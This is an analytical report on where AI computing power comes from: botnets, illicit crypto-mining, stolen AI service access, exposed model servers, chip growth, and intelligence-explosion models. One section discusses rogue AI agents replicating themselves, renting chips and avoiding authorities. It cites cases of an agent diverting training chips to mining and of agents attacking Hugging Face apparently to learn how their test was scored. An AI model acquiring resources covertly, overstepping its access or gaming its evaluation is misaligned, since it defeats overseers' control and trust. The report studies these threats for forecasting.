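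The gap between the numbers of addresses and machines widened as the count went on. Over a single hour, there were only 1.3% fewer machines than addresses, but over a day there were 36.5% fewer. About 4,690 new addresses appeared every hour, whereas over three quarters of the machines had appeared in the first two days.

Even an accurate count of infected machines overstates a botnet's computing power, because many of them are switched off at any moment. Stone-Gross and colleagues distinguish a botnet's footprint, which is all the machines infected over time, from its live population, which is the machines connected at the same moment. The Torpig botnet's live population averaged 48,532 machines, about a quarter of its ten-day footprint.

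The table converts the three counts into H100s, assuming that each computer performs 10¹¹ FLOP/s and an H100 runs at its 16-bit peak.

| What is counted | Number | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses over ten days | 1,247,642 | 126 |
| Infected machines over ten days | 182,800 | 18 |
| Machines online at once, on average | 48,532 | 5 |

Counting every IP address as a machine that was always on would overestimate the Torpig botnet's computing power 26-fold. Its owners used it to steal data, so most of its actual computing power probably went unused.

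### What office computers are worth for AI

Suppose a program controlled 200,000 online office computers, each performing 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Together they would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 20 H100s, before any losses from small memories or slow connections. At the August 2025 prices used earlier, renting 20 H100s costs $26 to $32 an hour, or $230,000 to $280,000 a year. Even if prices had tripled since then, a year's rental would cost less than a million dollars.

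An assumed speed of 10¹¹ FLOP/s is low for a new computer. In Berenbaum and Venkatachalam's tests, a recent Intel PC running an 8-billion-parameter model on its own generated 30 tokens per second. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 4.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s of useful work. If all 200,000 computers were this fast and did nothing else, they would match about 240 H100s at 40% utilisation. Renting that many H100s would cost $2.7 to $3.4 million a year.

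However, the comparison holds only for a model that fits on one PC. Dozens of office computers would have to share each copy of a trillion-parameter model, whereas 20 rented H100s could hold two copies. Training would be even harder, because the infected computers would have the same slow connections as a volunteer network and would drop out whenever an owner removed the program.

### What illicit mining has earned

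Cryptocurrency mining provides better evidence of how much computing power criminals have taken, because some of the payments are public. In *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) collected 4.5 million malware samples dating from 2007 to 2019 and found about a million mining programs among them. They grouped related programs into campaigns and looked up how much mining pools, in which miners share their rewards, had paid each campaign.

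They concentrated on Monero, a cryptocurrency that people can mine on ordinary computers. At least 2,235 campaigns had mined about 741,000 coins, or 4.4% of all Monero in circulation. The coins were worth $58 million when they were paid out. One campaign earned $20 million of this, and the ten largest mined 60% of the coins, while 99% of campaigns earned fewer than 100 coins each.

The true total is higher, because some pools did not publish their payments and the study left out mining in web browsers. The dollar value is also uncertain, since nobody knows when the criminals sold their coins.

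The recorded payments ran from July 2014 to April 2019, so together the campaigns earned about $12 million a year. At August 2025 prices, that income would be enough to rent roughly 900 to 1,100 H100s, about 0.005% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. This estimate measures what the money could buy rather than the speed of the infected computers, which were probably worth much less for AI than for mining Monero, a currency designed to be unsuitable for specialised chips.

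Bitcoin is a closer parallel to AI in this respect. Many of the malicious programs mined Bitcoin, but Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found less than $5,000 of earnings in the Bitcoin pools they could check. Specialised machines had made ordinary computers almost useless for mining it. AI chips have a similar advantage over office computers in training and running large models, though office computers are still useful for small ones.

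Some websites mined Monero on their visitors' computers for as long as a page stayed open, often without asking. *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining* (2018) found that Coinhive, the largest browser-mining service, supplied about 1.18% of Monero's mining power and earned 1,271 coins in four weeks. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (2018) estimated that a website as popular as Pornhub could earn up to $50,000 a day with Coinhive, but that the average income from browser mining was moderate.

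### Stolen access to AI models

Criminals who steal access to an AI service can use data-centre chips that already run a capable model, so they avoid the problems of memory and slow connections. The security industry calls this LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) reports on several cases that Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, investigated in 2026. Some victims received charges of over $100,000 in a single day, and some bills reached $1 million before the victim cut off access. In one case, the thief sent over 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, which cost nearly $1 million.

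A million dollars would rent 71 to 88 H100s for a year at August 2025 prices. The computing the thief received was probably worth less, because the price of an AI service also covers the provider's profit and other costs. For a few hours, though, the thief may have used far more chips than a botnet of office computers could match.

Stolen access to AI services rarely lasts, because the bills are noticeable and providers limit how many requests an account can make. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a case from May 2026 that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. The thief sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service slowed the account down. At that rate, the thief would have sent about 144 million in a day.

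Thieves also resell much of the access, so no single program has all of it. One reseller, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of leading models, while a similar legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Discounts reach 97%, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes a reseller that held 55 stolen keys for DeepSeek's models alone.

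The market for stolen AI accounts seems to be growing. Google reported in September 2026 that their average price had more than doubled that year, according to @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that Google also expects criminals to prioritize LLMjacking over illicit mining.

Some thieves use a victim's cloud account to run machines for their own use. In one case @IT describes, they started several machines with 48 virtual processors each and requested more RTX 6000 graphics cards. A few such cards can run an open model for a small group of users, but add very little to the computing power of anyone who already has a data centre.

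These cases do not show how much computing power is taken in total, because security companies see only their own customers and the incidents they investigate, and they are more likely to publicise large bills than small ones. Dollar figures also depend on the model used, so the same bill can represent very different amounts of computing.

### Open servers and free allowances

Some owners leave AI servers open to anyone on the internet, often by accident. Many of these servers run Ollama, a program for using open models on one's own machine. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites one count of nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers and another of 152,137 over 362 days. The second figure is over seven times as high, probably because it includes servers that were online only briefly and may count some more than once.

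*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) reports that the servers range from laptops to cloud machines. If they averaged a tenth of an H100's speed, which seems generous, 20,000 of them would equal 2,000 H100s. Using the larger count of servers would give an estimate of over 15,000 H100s, but most of those servers might never have been online at the same time.

A server can be exposed without outsiders using it. Elzer and colleagues ran four decoy servers for 84 days in 2026 and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most of these were automated attempts to find servers or check which models they offered. The decoys had no real model behind them, so the experiment measured interest in such servers, not how much computing outsiders take from them.

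Other people use free AI services in ways the providers do not allow. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies 513 open-source projects that let other programs use free access to chatbots and coding assistants. The projects, 93% of them created in 2026, draw on 64 AI services. Of the 62 services with published terms, 58 explicitly forbid at least one of the practices involved.

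Taking computing power through free plans, trials and promotional credits differs from stealing a paying customer's account. The number of projects has grown fast, but it doesn't measure how much computing they use. A popular project might serve thousands of people, or it might have thousands of curious visitors who never run it.

### AI agents that obtain computing power on their own

An AI agent could in principle run more and more copies of itself without any person in control. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined this possibility in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). It found no decisive barrier to such agents growing until they could do as much work as thousands or even millions of people. They would grow mainly by earning money and buying or renting chips, rather than by breaking into other people's machines.

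Renting also compares well with taking over office computers. For $280,000 a year, an agent could rent as much computing power as 200,000 office computers provide at 10¹¹ FLOP/s each, and the rented chips would have much better memory and connections.

How far a group of agents could grow depends on its income and on how much work each chip does. Suppose that one H100 running all day does the work of one person, an assumption that serves only to give a sense of scale. At August 2025 prices:

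- The work of 1,000 people would cost $11 to $14 million a year, about as much as all the campaigns in Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's study earned together.
- The work of a million people would cost $11 to $14 billion a year and take up about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity.

If each chip did the work of ten people, both costs would fall to a tenth. A successful criminal business could therefore probably afford thousands of human-equivalents, but millions would require an enormous income or much more efficient models. Such demand would also push up rental prices, and the calculation does not include that increase.

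Critics of the scenario argue that independent agents would have far less computing power than lawful developers. The 1,000 H100s in the first example equal 0.06% of the capacity available to OpenAI at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled that year. To keep up, the agents would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading companies improve their models, with a tiny fraction of the companies' chips and while avoiding the authorities. A larger operation would earn and spend more money, which would make it easier to find.

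Governments and cloud companies could also cut off the supply by checking who buys and rents chips. People who take the threat more seriously reply that chips are already spread around the world, many of them in gaming computers, and that some companies rent out servers with few identity checks. The authorities might be able to keep independent agents small but not shut down every copy.

The two sides differ most over what would happen if lawful developers slowed down. During a long pause, a small group of agents that kept improving itself could start to catch up, and its existence might make the pause harder to maintain. But a government that could make every major developer stop could probably also restrict chip sales to unknown buyers. The threat therefore seems most serious if governments can slow large companies but not control the rest of the market.

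Some critics worry more about AI systems inside the companies that develop them, where an agent may already have access to many chips. METR itself gave the threat of independent agents lower priority. It found no decisive barrier to such growth, so the growth seemed possible, but METR did not necessarily expect it.

There is no evidence yet that an AI system has gained significant computing power this way. The British government's AI Security Institute tests separate skills that an independent agent would need, such as obtaining money or computing power, but passing such a test does not by itself provide any machines. Alibaba has reported that an agent diverted chips to cryptocurrency mining during its training, which moved computing power within the company's own systems without adding any. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts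 AI models. METR concluded that the attack's main aim seemed to be finding out how the agents' test was scored.

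## Telling these gains apart from better hardware

A thief who runs AI models on someone else's account, or a company that rents chips from a rival, gains computing power without adding to the world's total. A new generation of chips does add to that total. Outsiders often cannot tell which has happened, because they see only that a developer has trained a larger model or served more users.

### Five sources of growth

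The table lists five possible sources of a rise in effective compute. "World total" means the combined rated speed of all AI chips.

| Source | Factor in the identity | Does the world total rise? | Ceiling | Does it repeat? | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips | P | Yes | None close enough to calculate | Yes, with each generation | Specifications and sales by model |
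| More chips | N | Yes | Money, factories and electricity | Yes, while spending grows | Number of chips sold |
| Larger share of existing chips | N | No | All the chips in the world | Until the share runs out | Developers' power use and rental contracts |
| Higher utilisation, availability or parallel efficiency | u, a, e | No, but the chips do more work | 100% | No | Activity records, repeated tests on the same chips |
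| Better algorithms | A | No | Unknown | So far, but unevenly | Compute needed to reach a fixed score |

A training run can also use more compute because it lasts longer (T in the identity). Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites an Epoch AI analysis of leading models trained since 2018, in which the length of training runs grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, the number of chips per run by 1.7, and the speed of those chips by 1.4. To compare two runs fairly, an analyst should first divide each one's compute by its duration.

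Suppose a developer's effective compute per day has risen 12-fold in a year. An analyst could trace the causes in five steps:

1. Compare the rated speed of the developer's chips with last year's. If it has grown fourfold, a factor of 3 remains to be explained.
2. Compare this with the world total. If the total has tripled, the developer's share has grown by 4/3 = 1.33.
3. Split the world's growth into speed and number. If the average chip is 1.6 times as fast, there are 3/1.6 = 1.9 times as many chips.
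4. Check how well the developer uses its chips. If utilisation has risen from 35% to 40%, that is a gain of 1.14.
5. Attribute the rest to algorithms, which gives 12/(4 × 1.14) = 2.6.

The analyst estimates the algorithmic gain last because no specification sheet lists the efficiency of algorithms. Any error in the earlier steps therefore ends up in the algorithmic figure. If the analyst had missed the rise in utilisation, algorithms would seem to have improved threefold.

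### Current growth rates

Most of the hardware rates below come from Epoch AI. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measured Nvidia's chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. For algorithms, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study from 2024, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares pairs of models that reach similar results with different amounts of training compute.

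| What grows | Factor per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power sold per quarter, since 2022 | 3.3 (2.7–4.1) | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| The same, since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips | 1.6 | 1.4 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Memory size and bandwidth of these chips | 1.2 | 3.3–3.4 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
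| Chip speed per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5 | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency, 2024 study | 2–6 | 5–12 months | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| Algorithmic efficiency, pairs of models | about 10 (2–400) | 4 months | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |

Epoch AI fitted the growth rate of 3.3 times a year to quarterly sales, though people often quote it as the growth of the world's computing capacity. The two rates differ when sales growth changes. According to Epoch AI, sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, and have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Suppose the world has one unit of computing power and buys two more in a year, tripling its total. If purchases then grow 2.5 times a year, it buys 5 units the next year and 12.5 the year after. The total rises from 3 to 8 and then to 20.5, so its growth slows to 2.7 and then 2.6 times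 a year. Growth in the actual world total slowed similarly, from roughly 3 times in 2025 to 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that more chips and faster chips contributed equally to this growth in the leading systems, with the number of chips and the speed of each one both growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. For world sales, the split can be much less even in a single year. The sales that Epoch AI lists add up to about 2.25 million chips for the third quarter of 2024 and 2.7 million for the same quarter of 2025. Their combined speed rose from 1.36 to 3.89 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips therefore grew only by a factor of 1.2, while their average speed grew by a factor of 2.4. Nvidia had moved to its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, and Amazon and Google were selling or installing fewer of their slowest models.

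The split also depends on what counts as one chip. A B200 contains two large pieces of silicon, called dies, whereas an H100 contains one. By Epoch AI's speed, price and power figures, a B200 is:

- 2.5 times as fast as an H100 per chip,
- 1.7 times as fast per dollar,
- 1.5 times as fast per watt,
- 1.3 times as fast per die.

Some of the improvement per chip therefore comes from more silicon in each package. Speed per dollar is a better measure for a developer with a fixed budget, while speed per watt matters more for one that cannot get more electricity.

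Average speed per dollar can improve even if no chip gets better. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the combined speed of all chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Google's TPU v6e has almost six times the H100's speed per dollar, partly because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the price Google pays its supplier, while the price Nvidia's customers pay includes Nvidia's large profit. The average therefore improves if Google buys more of its own chips and fewer of Nvidia's.

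### Hardware gains that look like software gains

H100-equivalents can also hide improvements in hardware. The world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times in a year. An analyst who saw the use of agents grow that much, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6 times, could mistakenly conclude that software had made the chips 1.8 times as productive.

But the estimate of 4.6 describes what the hardware could do, and deliberately ignores how good the software is. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Epoch AI's model gives a GB300 eight times the agentic capacity of an H200. The difference comes from memory, links between chips and support for low-precision numbers. Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak computing power but 73% of its capacity for agents. (In a test with the open model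 Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half the speed that Epoch AI's model predicted, so software may still have a lot to recover.)

The best way to measure gains from software is to test newer versions of the serving software on the same chip with the same AI model. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a public benchmark that could provide this data, because it tests different combinations of chips and serving software as they develop. If a GB300 produces 1.4 times as many tokens on the same task with this month's software as it did with last year's, none of the gain comes from hardware. An increase in a company's total output would not isolate the effect of software, since the company may also have bought chips or switched to a smaller model.

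### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

One widely used estimate is that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient over a decade, a gain of 2.7 times each year. Moore's law, the rule that chips improve about twofold every two years, would give only a 32-fold gain over the same period.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the gain from better algorithms depends heavily on how much compute a developer has. With 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, the gain may have been only 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware. The main reason is that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, has an advantage that grows with compute. It replaced LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time.

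At the scale of 2023's models, the switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gain in logarithmic terms. If the same share applied to the 22,000-fold estimate, the Transformer would have contributed a factor of about 1,300 and everything else a factor of 16. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data, the subject of Hoffmann and colleagues' work in the previous section. An annual average therefore makes progress look steadier than it was. Future growth may depend on whether researchers find another design as important as the Transformer.

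The choice of models also matters, especially when they were released close together. GPT-5 had a fivefold advantage over Grok 4, which came out a month earlier. If that monthly rate continued for a year, progress would be 5¹², or about 244 million times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives this example as a warning, and describes its own direct comparisons as quite unreliable because they rest on few models.

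Some of the largest estimates measure prices instead of operations. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. These falls reflect not only better algorithms but also cheaper chips, higher utilisation and lower profits. In *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that prices for models with open licences fell much less, and at similar rates for weaker and stronger models. Many companies can run the same open model, so competition probably keeps its price closer to the cost of running it.

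A tenfold fall in price can come from a fairly modest improvement in algorithms. Suppose a company charges $1 for a task that costs it 40 cents, and a year later charges 10 cents for one that costs it 8. Its cost has fallen only fivefold. If chips deliver 1.49 times the speed per dollar and utilisation has risen from 35% to 50%, a factor of 1.43, then algorithms account for the remaining factor of 5/(1.49 × 1.43), or about 2.3.

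Estimates of training compute that rely on an assumed utilisation can contain a similar error. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days perform 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 35% of their 16-bit peak and 3.8 × 10²⁵ at 50%. An analyst who assumes 35% for both runs will think they used the same compute. If the second run produces a better model, the analyst will attribute to better algorithms a gain of up to 1.43 times that came from higher utilisation.

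Calculating the number of operations from the model's size and number of training tokens avoids this error. However, a change in the algorithm can also affect utilisation. If a sparse model needs half the operations but runs at 60% of the previous utilisation, the developer gains only a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, even though A has doubled.

### The ceiling on utilisation, and what a gain is worth in months

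Raising utilisation from 35% to 50% multiplies useful work by 50/35 = 1.43. Better scheduling can multiply it by at most 1/0.35 = 2.86, which would require 100% utilisation. The developer could achieve a gain of 1.43 only once more, because the second would bring utilisation to 71% and a third would require 102%.

To compare a one-time gain with the growth in chips, one can ask how long the developer would otherwise have waited for the same increase. If capacity grows g times a year, it has grown gᵗ times after t years. Setting this equal to the gain k gives

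t = ln k / ln g.

With g = 3.3, a gain of 1.43 equals 0.357/1.194 = 0.30 years of growth, or 3.6 months. The table also shows the result for recent growth in chip sales and for a developer whose own compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has.

| Gain | At 2.5 times a year | At 3.3 times a year | At 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 (no failures, slow machines or uneven work) | 2.8 months | 2.2 months | 1.9 months |
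| 1.43 (utilisation from 35% to 50%) | 4.7 months | 3.6 months | 3.1 months |
| 2 | 9 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 2.86 (utilisation from 35% to 100%) | 14 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| 10 | 2.5 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |

A gain can therefore be worth more months just because chip growth has slowed. The right value of g is the growth of the developer's own capacity for a gain that one developer makes, and the growth of the world total for a method that everyone adopts.

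If the developer keeps utilisation as high on its new chips, its compute stays 1.43 times what it would have been, but grows no faster than before. Its lead therefore stays the same number of months. If utilisation falls back to 35% on the next generation of chips, the lead disappears.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic probably had over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the deal added up to 30% to that. At a growth rate of four times a year, this saved Anthropic up to 2.3 months of growth. The world's total compute did not change, because the deal only moved capacity from xAI to Anthropic.

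Most gains in share are harder to see, because a developer receives newly made chips that might otherwise have gone to someone else. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly fourfold growth a year. The world total tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share of it grew by a factor of about 4/3 = 1.33.

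A developer that starts with 10% of the world's capacity and keeps growing 1.33 times faster than the total will have half of it after

ln(0.5/0.1) / ln(4/3) = 5.6 years.

By then it will have used up most of this source of growth, since acquiring all the remaining AI chips could at most double its capacity once more. The larger share would have multiplied its compute by 5. Over the same 5.6 years, a world total that tripled every year would have grown 467-fold, although chip production probably could not grow that fast for that long.

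The result is sensitive to the starting share, which is uncertain because sold chips take time to install. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, but only 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI therefore puts OpenAI's share of operating chips between 10% and 15%. Starting from 15%, OpenAI's share would reach half in 4.2 years.

Competition would shorten this further, because developers cannot all take a larger share of the same stock. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of it and each company's share grows by a factor of 1.33 a year, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. The owners of the remaining chips would have to stop running recommendation systems, biology models and smaller developers' language models, or run them with very little compute.

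After that, leading developers could grow only as fast as the total. To keep the total growing fourfold a year, buyers would have to spend 2.7 times as much on chips each year as the year before (4/1.49), if speed per dollar keeps improving at its recent rate of 49% a year. If it improves by 30% a year, the older figure that Epoch AI uses, they would have to spend 3.1 times as much. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would reach $7 to $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

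Epoch AI's May analysis assumed that the largest cloud companies' investment would grow about 70% a year. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invested $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. If this makes the world's chip capacity grow faster, developers will take longer to reach a given share of it.

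The leading developers' spending is growing even faster, though. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts annual growth in compute spending at about fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Spending is an imperfect measure of their share of compute because it also depends on prices. Chip rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, so some of the extra spending may not have bought more computing power.

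### Two hard cases

Software that makes old chips useful again is the first case that does not fit neatly into the table. It raises availability if the chips were switched off, or utilisation if they were running slowly. It is not a hardware improvement, because the chips' rated speed stays the same. It also does not raise the world total as Epoch AI counts it, because that figure includes every chip sold and does not subtract retired ones.

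The gain could recur, because every generation of chips grows old, but it would usually be small. If the computing power sold each year grows g-fold annually, chips more than y years old make up g⁻ʸ of all computing power sold. Chips more than four years old therefore make up 2.6% if sales grow 2.5-fold a year and 0.8% if they grow 3.3-fold. The share of a whole generation falls more slowly because manufacturers keep selling it for years. At the end of 2024, generations older than the H100's still provided 23% of the computing power of Nvidia's AI chips, according to Epoch AI. A year later, the share was roughly 7%, based on Epoch AI's later estimate of Nvidia's sales.

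Old chips can be worth more than their arithmetic speed suggests. At the growth rates Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a four-year-old chip has a seventh of a new chip's arithmetic speed but over 40% of its memory size and bandwidth. For generating text, which memory often limits, the old chip could be worth three times its arithmetic rating. Even so, putting every chip over four years old back into use would add at most about 8% to the world's capacity for such work.

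The other hard case is slow-link training, which lets separate data centres work on one model. Suppose a company has two sites with 500,000 H100-equivalents each and joins them with a parallel efficiency of 0.9. The training run then has the equivalent of 900,000 instead of 500,000, a gain of 1.8 times. But if the second site was already doing useful work, the run has taken those chips from other projects, and the company's total output has fallen by 10%.

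The classification depends on what the chips at the second site would otherwise have done. If they would have sat idle because no job fit on them, joining the sites raises availability. If the company built two smaller sites because it could not power one site of their combined size, the software has helped it install more chips. The world's total number of chips may then rise sooner, but the added capacity still comes from newly made chips.

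Any loss of training efficiency counts against the gain. The penalty for training a 2.4-billion-parameter model with eight DiLoCo replicas is estimated at 1.35-fold. Eight equal sites would therefore give a run 8/1.35 = 5.9 times the effective compute of one site, even if communication took no time.

Joining sites could make individual training runs much larger without increasing the world's total computing power. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, an average of about 0.5% each. A developer with ten average sites could train on 5% of the world's capacity instead of 0.5%. It could get this tenfold increase only once from the same sites, and its other work there would have to stop during the run.

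## Whether a one-time gain can speed up later growth

A developer that gains computing power once can use it for research. If the research produces better algorithms, the developer can do more with the same chips, including more research. A one-time gain could therefore speed up growth for years, though its effect could also fade within months.

### Growth that runs out of machines

A program that spreads to existing machines can grow quickly at first, because each machine helps it find more. It slows down as fewer machines remain. The logistic equation describes this pattern:

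dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K),

where x is the number of machines, k the early growth rate and K the largest number the program can reach. While x is small, growth is almost exponential. When x reaches K, the bracket is zero and growth stops.

Suppose a network starts with 1,000 H100s and at first doubles every month. Let K be 63,000, the earlier rough estimate of the data-centre capacity that such a network could use. The network reaches half of K after six months, 90% after nine and 99% after less than 13. If K were twice as large, the network would reach the halfway point only one month later. Once the network is close to K, it can grow only as fast as K does, and K's growth depends mostly on how many chips the factories make.

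### Growth that feeds back

Software and chips have much more room to improve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops that could start once AI systems do the work themselves.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone speeds up progress | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
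| Software | Algorithms, training methods and data | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing methods | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold |

The percentages are rough judgements and leave out regulation and conflict. How much software can improve is just as uncertain. Forethought assumes that the first AI system as good as top human experts will take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, while a person learns with the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP. Matching human efficiency would be a 10⁵-fold improvement, and Forethought guesses that a further 10⁷-fold improvement is possible.

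Extra compute from existing machines could feed any of these loops, but the software loop would respond first because it doesn't require building factories. The loops can strengthen one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. In its simulation, when AI automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the equations reach a singularity, a point of infinite growth, within six years.

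### The overhang argument

A computing overhang, as defined on the forum LessWrong, is a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. If the first AI system with general human abilities needed only a small fraction of the available hardware, its owner could copy it onto many computers at once. The number of copies could then grow much faster than the supply of chips.

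Production planning is an example of such unused potential. LessWrong cites a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, which found that computers solved a standard planning problem 43 million times as fast in 2003 as in 1988. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000. A problem that took one minute in 2003 would have taken 82 years in 1988, but the 1988 computer could have solved it in 17 hours with the 2003 algorithm.

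The argument is weaker today because frontier models run on chips that already have paying users. These chips are also scarce, as the rise in rental prices in early 2026 suggests. The largest models also need too much memory to spread to idle office computers. A new system would have to replace other work on its developer's own chips or outbid the people who rent chips elsewhere.

However, a developer has a kind of overhang in its own fleet whenever it finishes training a model. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as generating text. The chips that train a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days could therefore generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 90, if they were equally efficient at both tasks. That is 5.8 million tokens per second, enough for about 450,000 copies of the model, each writing ten words per second.

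In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) also estimate that a developer could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expect many millions within a few years. But each copy may not do as much work as one researcher. If a system needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. The overhang would then be small at first and grow as developers made the system more efficient.

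### The software loop in symbols

Let S be the efficiency of AI software and R the total research done so far, with both starting at 1. Eth and Davidson define the returns parameter r as the number of times software doubles when total research doubles, so

S = Rʳ.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of compute C. Software that is twice as efficient lets twice as many of them run, so research proceeds at the rate

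dR/dt = CS.

Together, the two equations give the growth rate of software:

(dS/dt)/S = rC × S^(1 − 1/r).

If r is 1, the exponent is zero and software grows at a constant rate. If r is below 1, the exponent is negative, so growth slows as software improves. If r is above 1, growth speeds up.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two such systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months, and progress is slowing (r = 0.63). If it takes only three papers, they need 1.5 months, and progress is speeding up (r = 1.7). In the second case, the doubling times of 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on add up to eight months, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite at that point.

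Doubling C makes software follow the same path twice as fast. With r below 1, the path gets flatter, so the developer reaches the harder improvements sooner. Growth doubles at first and then falls back towards the rate it would have had anyway, though the developer keeps its better software.

If r is above 1, growth accelerates, and the extra compute makes it accelerate sooner. The extra compute does not change r, so in this model growth would have accelerated without it. However, if people still did most of the research, the extra compute could start an acceleration by letting the developer run enough AI researchers to contribute more than people do.

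Past estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson report Epoch AI's central estimates of 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints) and 1.4 for image recognition. They put r for AI software at 1–4 after allowing for improvements left out of these estimates. Because researchers had more hardware every year during the periods studied, Eth and Davidson lower the range to 0.5–2 for a fixed amount of hardware. Forethought cites another estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4–3.6.

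### Do experiments need more chips?

AI researchers usually have to run experiments to find out whether their ideas work, so a million of them would be of little use if they all had to wait for the same chips. This is the main reason to doubt that software could improve ever faster on fixed hardware.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the objection with a formula that economists use for production:

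Y = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Y is the pace of progress, C is compute and L is the amount of research labour, all relative to today. The parameter ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative and compute stays at 1, the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however much labour the developer adds. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes for different values of ρ.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
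|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Epoch AI has used a value of about −0.4, taken from a study of American manufacturing. Forethought reports second-hand that economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15. At these values, progress could speed up by a factor of at most about 2 to 100.

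Forethought considers the lower speeds implausible. The economic studies usually cover cases where labour per unit of capital varies only about twofold, whereas AI could increase research labour many thousandfold. The studies also count workers without adjusting for how clever they are or how fast they think. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

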